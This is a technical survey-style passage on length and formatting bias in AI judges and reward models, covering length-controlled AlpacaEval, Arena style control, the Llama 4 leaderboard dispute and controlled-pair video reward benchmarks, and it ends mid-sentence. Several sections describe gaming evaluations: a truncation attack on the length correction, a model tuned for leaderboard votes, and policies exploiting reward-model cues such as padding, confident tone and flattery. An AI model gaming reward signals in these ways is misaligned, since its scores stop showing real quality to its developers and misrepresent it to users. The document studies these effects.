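Suppose generator A beats generator B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and A usually writes the longer answer.

| | Comparisons | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 520 | 65% |
| A's answer is shorter | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

A logistic regression can fit both rates with one term for the generators and one for length, where length counts as +1 if A's answer is longer and −1 if it is shorter. In log-odds, 65% is 0.62 and 40% is −0.41. The generator term is their midpoint, 0.11, and the length term is half their difference, 0.51. Setting the length term to zero leaves 0.11, a win rate of 52.7%, which removes almost three-quarters of A's lead over an even split.

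A simpler method averages the two win rates with equal weight, which gives 52.5%. Both methods depend heavily on the 200 comparisons in which A wrote less. If A had always written more, we could not tell from the data whether A was a strong generator or just benefited from writing longer responses.

### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has a version of GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of reference answers, also by GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted the judge's verdicts with three terms:

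P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(model + length + instruction)

- model = θ_m − θ_b, the difference in strength between the model m and the reference model b
- length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)
- instruction = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ, where γ is the difficulty of the prompt and the ψ values are how strongly it affects each model

The tanh function flattens out, so additional words matter less and less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, and a difference of three counts as 0.995.

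To get the adjusted win rate, they drop the length term and average the remaining prediction over all prompts:

length-controlled win rate = average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ)

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" estimates prompt difficulty once, from all models together, and fits the other terms of its regression separately for each model. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change existing scores.

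To test the adjustment, they told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
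| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to write more raised its win rate by 14 points before the length adjustment and by under 2 points after it. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from writing more after the adjustment, either because its longer answers were better or because the correction was too weak.

Adjusting for length also changed the leaderboard. A Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were 2.3 times as long. After the adjustment, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%.

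The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with the Chatbot Arena, a voting website now called Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.07). The Arena did not yet adjust its own ranking for length, so the higher correlation means that the corrected AI verdicts agreed better with unadjusted human votes. GPT-4 Turbo may have overvalued length more than the voters did, but the voters could still have had a length bias.

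### Gaming the correction

Developers can exploit the length adjustment itself. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They therefore added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the prediction to 12.2%.

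They also compared their regression with two simpler corrections. The length-balanced version averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, as in the example above. The length-normalised version divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Points gained by truncation | Variation between concise, standard and verbose | Correlation with the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
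| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

Balancing fails badly against truncation because the few intact answers get as much weight as all the truncated ones.

### Style control on the Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the Arena, introduced a similar correction for human votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

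P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

Here s is a generator's strength, g is the weight of a style feature, and z is a rescaled version of (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value). Before rescaling, this ratio is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens and 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
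| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, one standard deviation of extra length raises the win rate from 50% to 56%, while one of extra list formatting raises it only to 51%. The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression, so most of the apparent benefit of lists was shared with length.

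Movva and colleagues, by contrast, found a 19-point advantage for formatted answers in LMArena votes at equal word count. The estimates are hard to compare, partly because the Arena's regression has a term for each generator. If a generator formats nearly every answer, that term can absorb much of the benefit of formatting. The style weights therefore come mostly from answers that depart from their generator's usual style.

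Some generators moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Generator | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Small models that wrote long, well-formatted answers lost the most. The top two generators kept their places.

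### What the Arena does in 2026

Style control is now the text leaderboard's default view, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The right correction can differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search ranking would use the plain Bradley–Terry model by default for the time being, because style affected votes differently in search.

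In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to its regression after it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, where two randomly chosen models take over an ongoing chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the earlier replies. The second effect is a confound from generator identity, which the regression now estimates and removes.

The video rankings have no style-controlled version, and adding one would be difficult. If every generator has one fixed duration and resolution, as the generators listed for VideoReward's training data do, the votes can't separate the effect of these settings from the generator's strength.

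The effect of a setting can be separated from the effect of the generator when the same generator appears with several settings. Arena added Grok Imagine's video model at both 480p and 720p in early 2026. If the two versions differ only in resolution, the gap between their scores would measure how much voters value the higher resolution in that generator's clips.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that it fell to fifth with style control. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version of Maverick later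 ranked 32nd.

According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and Meta had labeled the model as experimental. In a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could come near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning.

Style control lowered the tuned model by three places, while the standard version ranked 30 places lower. Ranks exaggerate such differences because many models had nearly the same score, according to The Decoder. Even so, length and formatting probably don't explain the whole gap. The tuned answers may have been better in other ways, or voters may have liked something the regression didn't measure, such as a friendly tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control by counting emojis and rating each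 answer's sentiment from very negative to very positive.

A developer who can test many versions of a model has a good chance of finding one that benefits from an unmeasured feature. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on the Arena and published only selected scores. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena had capacity to test. Equal access answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but it does not prevent selection. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the leaderboard lists only models generally available to the public, but a developer can still release whichever version scored best.

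### Comparing answers within a length band

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by changing the reference answer. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers for each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. This requires new comparisons, but no assumption about how length affects the verdict.

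To check both methods, 25 researchers and technology professionals compared answers against the original references and against the length-matched ones. "Enhanced" answers come from a prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic.

| Answers | People, original reference | People, matched reference | Length-Controlled AlpacaEval | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
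| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% | 25.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% | 31.0% | 7.4% |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled figures with the first column and conclude that the regression is unreliable. But the first column reports people's judgments of answers of different lengths, while the regression predicts a result at equal length, so the second column is a fairer test. Across all nine combinations of model and prompt, the regression's average error is 13.6 points against the first column and 8.3 against the second. AdapAlpaca's error is about 1 point, although its task is easier because its judge was given the same pairs as the people.

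The regression still overestimates the win rates of concise answers from Llama and Qwen, by 18 and 22 points respectively. Concise answers are probably almost always shorter than the reference, so the regression has few comparisons near equal length to fit.

Very long answers may cause the same problem. Hu and colleagues also scored the GPT-4 answers from each band against the original references, which average 364 words.

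| Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The regression works well for the first four bands, where the same model's scores stay within about 11 points of each other. In the last band, the raw win rate falls by 4 points but the adjusted rate falls by 18. The longest answers may be somewhat worse, but such a large drop looks like overcorrection.

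AdapAlpaca has its own weaknesses. Answers of 30 and 190 words fall in the same length band, which may be why GPT-4's concise answers won only 30% of the time against GPT-4's own short references. A strict word limit can also make a reference answer worse, for example by forcing GPT-4 to pad it.

Length bands can also show how much of a gain from training remains when answers are of similar length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the model Tülu 2 before and after DPO, which made their answers about 40% longer. Win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, but by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. All of these win rates are below 20%, where log-odds are a better measure of change. In log-odds, between half and two-thirds of the improvement remained on AdapAlpaca.

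### When the longer answer says more

In the opening example, A won 65% of comparisons when its answer was longer and 40% when it was shorter. Voters who liked long answers could have produced those numbers, but so could voters who ignored length, if A's shorter answers tended to leave out a necessary step. In the second case, A's 60% win rate would be fully deserved, but the regression would still reduce it to 52.7%.

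Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's verdict. A model may write longer answers because it explains more, and the judge may prefer them for the added explanation. Setting the length term to zero removes this whole effect, whether the extra words were explanation or padding. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

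DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) tested whether longer answers are better in small vision-language models, measuring accuracy instead of preference. It compared models trained on the company's own curated data, which answer briefly, with models that give ordinary verbose answers and models that reason step by step. Ordinary verbosity did not improve accuracy in any of eight groups of tasks. Step-by-step reasoning was more accurate than brief answers in four groups at 2 billion parameters, but in only one at 4 billion. DatologyAI has an interest in showing that brief answers are good enough, but its results still include tasks where the extra words helped.

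In one case the company could not separate length from accuracy. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 30 tokens per answer and Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284, so their length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%. A regression would still estimate how the two models compare at equal length, but almost no data would support the estimate.

Whether to use the raw or the length-adjusted score depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot may want the raw win rate, because useful detail should count, but someone training a policy has more reason to adjust for length, because the policy will learn to pad its answers if padding is rewarded. To find out how much of the length effect is bias, researchers have to vary length deliberately. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind, but Arena's later work on sentiment still relied on observational data.

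## Can pairs be built so that only one property differs?

Researchers can come close to isolating some properties of video. If they shuffle or repeat a clip's own frames, for example, its generator, length and resolution stay the same. Text is harder, because an edit that makes an answer longer usually changes its content too. Controlled pairs have exposed a serious weakness in video reward models. The best one scores a clip above a version with its segments out of order only 61% of the time. Training on such pairs greatly reduces this weakness but has mixed effects on results in other tests.

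### Matching lengths

The simplest control is to select pairs whose outputs are already similar. *VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,563 pairs of written answers to questions about videos. The preferred answers average 102.9 words and the rejected ones 104.6, and the differences within pairs cluster around zero. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of minimal length bias.

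Part of the similarity comes from the format, however, because each answer in 413 pairs is just a multiple-choice option or a yes or no. The researchers deliberately chose answers of similar length only in the safety part (351 pairs), so the overall average could hide a length cue in another part. In each of the 516 knowledge and reasoning pairs, the same model wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, which controls for generator identity instead of length.

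A stricter method makes all outputs the same length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and used four language models as judges. In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

The researchers then set a word budget for each summary of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft and gave the model the difference from the target, and the model revised until the summary was within 10% of it. Only 7% to 60% of first drafts were within range, depending on the model, so asking for a length was not enough. With the budget enforced, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about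 one.

Cutting a summary to fit a budget can remove facts as well as words, so the fall from 74% to 57% may not be due to length bias alone. The remaining preference is hard to explain by length alone when the summaries differ so little in length. Perhaps one generator tends to use its full budget and also writes better summaries.

With length controlled, swapping the order of the two summaries changed which one the judges chose in 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to pick a winner. They usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Allowing ties and having the judges assess each summary in writing first reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, but more than half of the comparisons then ended in a tie in both orders. No people judged these summaries, so the study doesn't show whether the controlled verdicts are closer to human preferences.

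### Balancing generators

Matching length does not remove generator identity as a cue. In the length-matched part of EmoPrefer, generator names alone predicted the labels about as well as trained judges did. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data so that each generator wins half of its pairs against each other generator.

This can make the labels less reliable. Suppose generator A's output is truly better in 80 of 100 pairs and annotators choose wrongly 10% of the time. A then gets 74 wins and B gets 26, and eight of B's wins are mistakes. Keeping 26 wins for each generator discards 48 pairs and raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 17%. Having several annotators judge each pair, which Yang and colleagues also recommend, would reduce this problem.

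Wang and colleagues match the task instead, giving both generators the same image, caption and camera movements. Their test set, WorldReward-Bench, has 760 such pairs, and three annotators judge camera control, appearance and motion separately. This prevents a clip from winning because its scene was easier, but the two generators still differ in every other respect.

### Starting two clips from the same footage

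Two clips from the same generator can differ greatly in how much they move. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) found in *DenseDPO* that human labels can cause the same loss of motion as VideoDPO's automatic labels, because annotators tend to favour slow clips.

Their solution was to start both clips from the same real video. They mix the video with random noise and have the generator remove the noise:

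noisy start = (1 − η) × real video + η × random noise

The two clips use different noise but the same η, which sets how much of the original is lost. The early steps of noise removal determine a clip's overall motion, and this procedure skips those steps, so the two clips have similar motion but differ in detail. An η of 0.75 is low enough to preserve the motion.

Policies trained on these pairs still produced clips with motion, but the clips had lower visual quality and followed prompts less well than those from policies trained on ordinary pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in closely matched pairs. They overcame the problem by having annotators label short segments, such as one-second segments, instead of whole clips. In over 60% of pairs, each clip was better in at least one segment. With a third as many labeled pairs, the resulting policy matched the ordinarily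 trained policy on quality and prompt-following and produced much more motion.

### Editing one property of a text

A language model can rewrite an answer to change its style, as in RM-Bench, but it rarely changes only what the researcher asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos when rewriting a text for another purpose. They adjusted for such side effects by rewriting twice.

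Suppose a reward model scores a cheerful answer with typos at 1.0. Cheerfulness is worth 0.5 points, and correcting the typos is worth 0.3. A gloomy rewrite that also corrects the typos then scores 0.8, so comparing it with the original suggests that cheerfulness is worth only 0.2. Rewriting the gloomy version to be cheerful again gives a score of 1.3. Neither rewrite has typos, so their scores differ by the correct 0.5.

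Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and their influence on the score simply adds to that of the property under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model will tend to add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten it, so these side effects would not cancel.

Small factual edits can change one property of a text while keeping most others fixed. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text reward models on web captions paired with altered copies. For instance, changing "red fence" to "blue fence" makes a caption wrong but keeps its author, length and style. Nobody has to label these pairs, because the original counts as better.

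Having the same author write both sides of a pair matters. A reward model trained instead to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below chance. It had apparently learned differences between human and model captions that did not carry over to other comparisons.

Even these edits don't perfectly isolate one property. About a third of the altered captions are around 5% shorter than the originals, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that the reward models still learned to use length, in opposite directions in the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. The choice of edits also affects what a reward model learns. Two models trained on separate halves of the edits had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in recognising captions that described things not in the image.

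Similar edits work for longer records. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took good logs of AI agents using software tools and added a single flaw to the agent's text, such as an outdated constraint, without changing the tool calls or their results. Most of their benchmark, however, comes from natural attempts, which they selected partly by length.

### The eight interventions of IsoVRBench

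The most thorough use of controlled pairs in video is IsoVRBench, published in October 2026 by Li and colleagues, who also built the predictor based on generator identity. Each pair begins with an anchor, a five-second clip from the generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. The researchers alter the clip or generate a new one with something changed, and the anchor always counts as better. They set three conditions for such an intervention:

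- People should notice the change and prefer the anchor on the property being tested.
- Nothing but that property should change.
- The altered clip should look like something a generator might plausibly produce.

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight interventions. The last two columns show the highest accuracy among nine reward models (ties count as errors) and how often human raters preferred the anchor on the tested property.

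| Intervention | How the other clip differs | Tests | Best reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Six segments in a different order | Motion | 60.8% | 100% |
| Frame Hold | 8 to 12 frames, each held until the next | Motion | 71.6% | 93% |
| Motion Re-gen | New motion between frames kept from the anchor | Motion | 84.7% | 100% |
| Attribute Edit | One attribute of the prompt changed or removed | Match to prompt | 78.9% | 98% |
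| Reduced Steps | 8 processing steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 80.5% | 84% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | Smaller generator, same first frame | Overall quality | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weak Gen | Smaller generator, same prompt | Overall quality | 89.6% | 98% |
| Weakest Gen | Still smaller generator, same prompt | Overall quality | 81.6% | 100% |

The human figures come from 45 pairs per intervention. Raters judged visual quality, motion and match to the prompt separately, and could call a tie. They agreed with the intended label on 347 of 360 pairs and marked all 64 control pairs of identical clips as ties. The samples are small, so even 45 out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of about 92%.

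Li and colleagues checked the second condition most carefully for Motion Re-gen. When raters compared the visual quality of whole clips, they preferred the anchor in 17 of the 20 cases where they chose a side. When they compared single frames, they preferred the anchor in none of 17 cases. Of 45 further frame pairs, they judged 41 equal and split three to one on the rest. The frames looked equally good, so the worse motion had apparently influenced their judgments of the clips' visual quality. Asking annotators to judge one property at a time may therefore not be enough to separate the properties in the labels.

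Temporal Shuffle holds picture content constant more strictly because it uses exactly the same frames, but it also creates abrupt jumps where the segments meet. A viewer could reject the shuffled clip because of those jumps alone, so the test does not separate noticing the jumps from following the order of events.

### Reward models and frame order

VideoReward has the highest average accuracy across the eight interventions, at 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. It also scores highest of the nine reward models on shuffled clips, at 60.8%, and six of the nine score 50% or lower. Two general-purpose models used as judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, score 58.9% and 57.1%, so the weakness is not specific to models trained as reward models.

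Counting ties as errors makes some results look worse than guessing. VisionReward scores 27.7% on shuffled clips, but 47.4% when its ties are dropped. VideoReward rarely gives a tie, so its score rises only from 60.8% to 61.0%.

The researchers tested whether reward models do poorly because they see too few frames, giving each model from 4 to 48 frames, or as many as it could accept. At its best settings, VideoReward reached 66.1% on shuffled clips and 82.3% on Frame Hold. On average, going from four frames to a model's maximum added 4.4 points on Frame Hold but only 1.5 on shuffled clips, where GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points. More frames make a stutter easier to detect, but to detect a wrong order, a model must relate moments that are further apart.

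The strength of an intervention also affects accuracy. When the researchers used 16 processing steps instead of 8 for the worse clip, which makes it less degraded, accuracy fell by 7.4 to 14.2 points for eight of the nine reward models. Comparing scores on two interventions therefore can't show which property a reward model is more sensitive to, because one change may be larger than the other.

### Published rankings do not predict the failure

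Li and colleagues compared how the nine reward models rank on five published benchmarks with how they rank on the two interventions that reuse the anchor's frames. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Published benchmark | Rank correlation with Temporal Shuffle | Rank correlation with Frame Hold |
|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 0.15 | 0.73 |
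| GenAI-Bench | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| VBench-2.0 | 0.09 | −0.61 |
| TemporalBench | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| TempCompass | 0.28 | 0.72 |

None of the correlations with Temporal Shuffle is statistically significant. With only nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But the individual results leave little doubt that a model can rank highly on a benchmark and still fail on frame order. UnifiedReward-2.0 has the best score on VideoGen-RewardBench but gets only 53.1% of shuffled pairs right, even without ties. VideoReward is the best on shuffled clips but comes third on VideoGen-RewardBench, seventh on GenAI-Bench and last on VBench-2.0.

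TemporalBench and TempCompass, which are meant to test an understanding of time, don't predict accuracy on shuffled clips either. In the versions used here, a model chooses between captions for a single video. TempCompass rankings correlate most strongly with Attribute Edit (0.80), which tests whether a clip matches its prompt.

VideoGen-RewardBench shows almost nothing about how well models judge frame order. This failure is fairly specific, because the benchmark is a reasonable guide to which models detect stuttering.

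### Reward models trained on controlled pairs

The same procedure can produce training data at almost any scale. Li and colleagues made 160,000 more pairs, 20,000 per intervention, from prompts outside the benchmark. On these pairs they trained two reward models with the same design and size as VideoReward. IsoVRM-Q2 starts from a general vision-language model and uses no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR starts from VideoReward, which had already been trained on human preferences.

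| Test | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | 60.8% | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

The large gain on shuffled clips shows that models of this size can learn to detect them. But the training and test pairs use the same eight interventions, so the test covers new prompts but not new kinds of damage. Both models reach at least 99% on six of the interventions. They could also reach such high scores by recognising the traces that each intervention leaves, such as repeated frames.

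The other four rows are a better test of whether the training generalises, because their labels come from people. IsoVRM-Q2 does better than VideoReward on one benchmark and worse on three, which is still a good result for a model trained without human preferences. IsoVRM-VR gains 7.2 points on VBench-2.0, loses 1.7 on GenAI-Bench and barely changes on VideoGen-RewardBench. MJ-Bench-Video has only 116 pairs, so the 2.6-point gain there amounts to three pairs.

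The VBench-2.0 gain may come partly from separating strong generators from weak ones. By IsoVRM-VR's scores, CogVideo wins 9.7% of its comparisons and Kling wins 81.2%, a much wider gap than the 28.1% and 64.6% in people's choices. A perfectly consistent judge would also produce a wider gap than people, whose choices vary, so the wider gap doesn't prove that the model relies on generator identity. But it makes the gain weak evidence that the model judges individual clips better.

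Three of the eight interventions replace the generator, which can change visual quality, motion and match to the prompt at once. Li and colleagues deliberately let these pairs differ in more than one property. When they left these pairs out of the training data, IsoVRM-Q2 lost 1.9 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, 1.6 on GenAI-Bench and 0.5 on MJ-Bench-Video. Most of its performance on those benchmarks therefore came from pairs in which the same generator made both clips.

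### Generators trained on their scores

The researchers next trained three copies of a smaller Wan generator, one with VideoReward and one with each of the two new reward models. Annotators compared the generators' outputs on 80 new prompts, judging each of the 240 pairs three times. They preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 generator to the VideoReward generator 56.2% of the time, and the IsoVRM-VR generator to the VideoReward generator 57.1% of the time. They preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 generator to the IsoVRM-VR generator 54.6% of the time.

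These leads are small, and the verdicts were inconsistent. Two passes over the same comparison agreed only 59.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Each win rate is based on 240 decisions, but these cover the same 80 prompts three times, so they provide less information than decisions on 240 separate prompts would.

VBench-2.0 also scores generators automatically on 18 dimensions. The table shows the average and some of the largest changes.

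| VBench-2.0 score | Before training | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 dimensions | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Multi-view consistency | 30.7 | 33.4 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Diversity | 47.6 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
| Human anatomy | 84.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| Changing spatial relationships | 27.5 | 47.8 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Order of motions | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
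| Plausibility of motion | 44.8 | 43.1 | 37.9 | 41.4 |

The higher averages depend heavily on multi-view consistency. Without that dimension, the IsoVRM-Q2 generator falls from 0.8 points ahead of the VideoReward generator to 1.3 behind. The IsoVRM-VR generator's lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.6, and dropping diversity too turns it into a deficit of 0.4. Li and colleagues state that dropping multi-view consistency alone reverses the IsoVRM-VR lead, but this is inconsistent with their scores by dimension. Their 95% interval for the IsoVRM-VR lead runs from −1.9 to +7.8 points, so the automatic scores do not establish an overall improvement.

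Reward models that were better at detecting shuffled clips did not produce generators that were better at ordering motions. All three generators score lower on the order of motions than the generator did before training, and the IsoVRM-VR generator scores lowest even though its reward model was the best at Temporal Shuffle. Generators rarely produce clips with segments in the wrong order, so penalising this may correct little.

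### Comparing one property with another

Controlled pairs show that a smooth clip is better than a stuttering one and that a sharp clip is better than a blurred one, but not whether people would prefer a sharp clip that stutters or a blurred one that moves smoothly.

If a reward model's score is a × smoothness + b × sharpness, any positive a and b rank every one-property pair correctly. A model with a = 10 and b = 1 therefore gets the same accuracy on those pairs as one with a = 1 and b = 10, but the two rank many ordinary clips differently. The ratio learned in training would depend on how strong the interventions were and how many pairs of each kind the data contained, not on how much people care about each property.

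Human choices between clips that differ in several ways can supply this information. IsoVRM-VR, which learned from both kinds of pair, did better than IsoVRM-Q2 on all four human-labeled benchmarks. Controlled pairs seem more useful alongside human preferences than in place of them, although annotators slightly preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2.

None of IsoVRBench's interventions targets duration or resolution, but the same method could test both. For resolution, a clip could be shrunk and enlarged again. Duration is harder to isolate, because cutting a clip short may also remove part of the action that the prompt asked for.

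### Longer videos in SLVMEval

Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *SLVMEval*, made changes of both kinds to real videos averaging 19 minutes, the longest of which runs for almost three hours. They damaged a few short clips within each video in one of ten ways and counted the original as better. These are the results for five of the ten:

| Change to the selected clips | People | GPT-5 | VideoScore |
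|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution halved, then enlarged again | 91.8% | 85.8% | 33.8% |
| Background replaced | 95.0% | 98.9% | 71.2% |
| Clips removed | 84.7% | 51.3% | 34.5% |
| Clips moved to another point in the video | 86.6% | 50.3% | 46.3% |
| Motion replaced by a still frame | 95.9% | 35.3% | 48.6% |

People did better than every automatic judge on nine of the ten changes. GPT-5 did no better than chance on moved clips, a change in order that people usually noticed. This agrees with IsoVRBench.

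GPT-5's failure on still frames does not show that it cannot judge motion. Matsuda and colleagues removed the motion from each clip by repeating its middle frame. But GPT-5 could not accept all the frames, so they gave it only the middle one. It would therefore have received almost the same image for the original and the damaged version.

Removing clips changes a video's length as well as its content, so a judge that always chose the longer video would be right every time. VideoScore chose the shorter video in about two-thirds of pairs, and the blurred version about as often. It does not seem to favour length or sharpness here, but it received at most 48 frames per video, which may have included few of the affected clips.

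The original videos were made by people, so the results may not apply to generated ones. The supplement to *SLVMEval* reports a check of this, but only on clips lasting a few seconds and only for how well a video matches its prompt. The ranking of automatic judges was similar whether they compared real videos with damaged ones or with generated ones, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

The high human scores also depend on which pairs the researchers kept. Five crowd workers inspected each damaged video. The researchers dropped a pair if any worker thought the damage had failed completely, or if clear successes did not outnumber partial ones. According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, they kept 2,472 of 4,239 pairs. They kept only 131 of the 446 pairs with reduced resolution, so in most cases at least some workers saw little or no effect from halving the resolution of a few clips.

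## Does passing a benchmark show that the bias is gone?

Passing a benchmark does not show that a repair has removed a bias. A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of outputs, but a policy trained with the repaired model writes new ones and may exploit a different cue that the model still rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that tests on fixed outputs can't rule it out, but their direct evidence of it comes from one small policy. Benchmark accuracy still helps developers avoid poor reward models, but it is much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

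### Checked on one set of answers, used on another

Suppose a reward model overrates both long answers and confident ones. A developer corrects the scores for length and confirms, on a few thousand stored answers, that the scores no longer rise with length. A policy then trains on the corrected scores. Padding no longer raises its reward, but sounding certain still does, so the policy may drop phrases like "I'm not entirely sure". The developer can't detect this change from the stored answers, because other systems wrote them before the correction existed.

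This can happen only if reward models respond to several correlated cues. There is good evidence that they respond to several. In *One Bias After Another*, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested 17 features of answers on Skywork-V2-Llama-8B while keeping length constant. The reward model favoured ten features that an AI judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

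Length is also correlated with other cues. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after accounting for the model and the post. Rewarding brevity could therefore also encourage flattery. However, when the same models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, the verdict was not clearly related to length.

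### Subtracting one feature

Many repairs amount, at least roughly, to a subtraction. A linear regression on the test outputs divides the score into parts:

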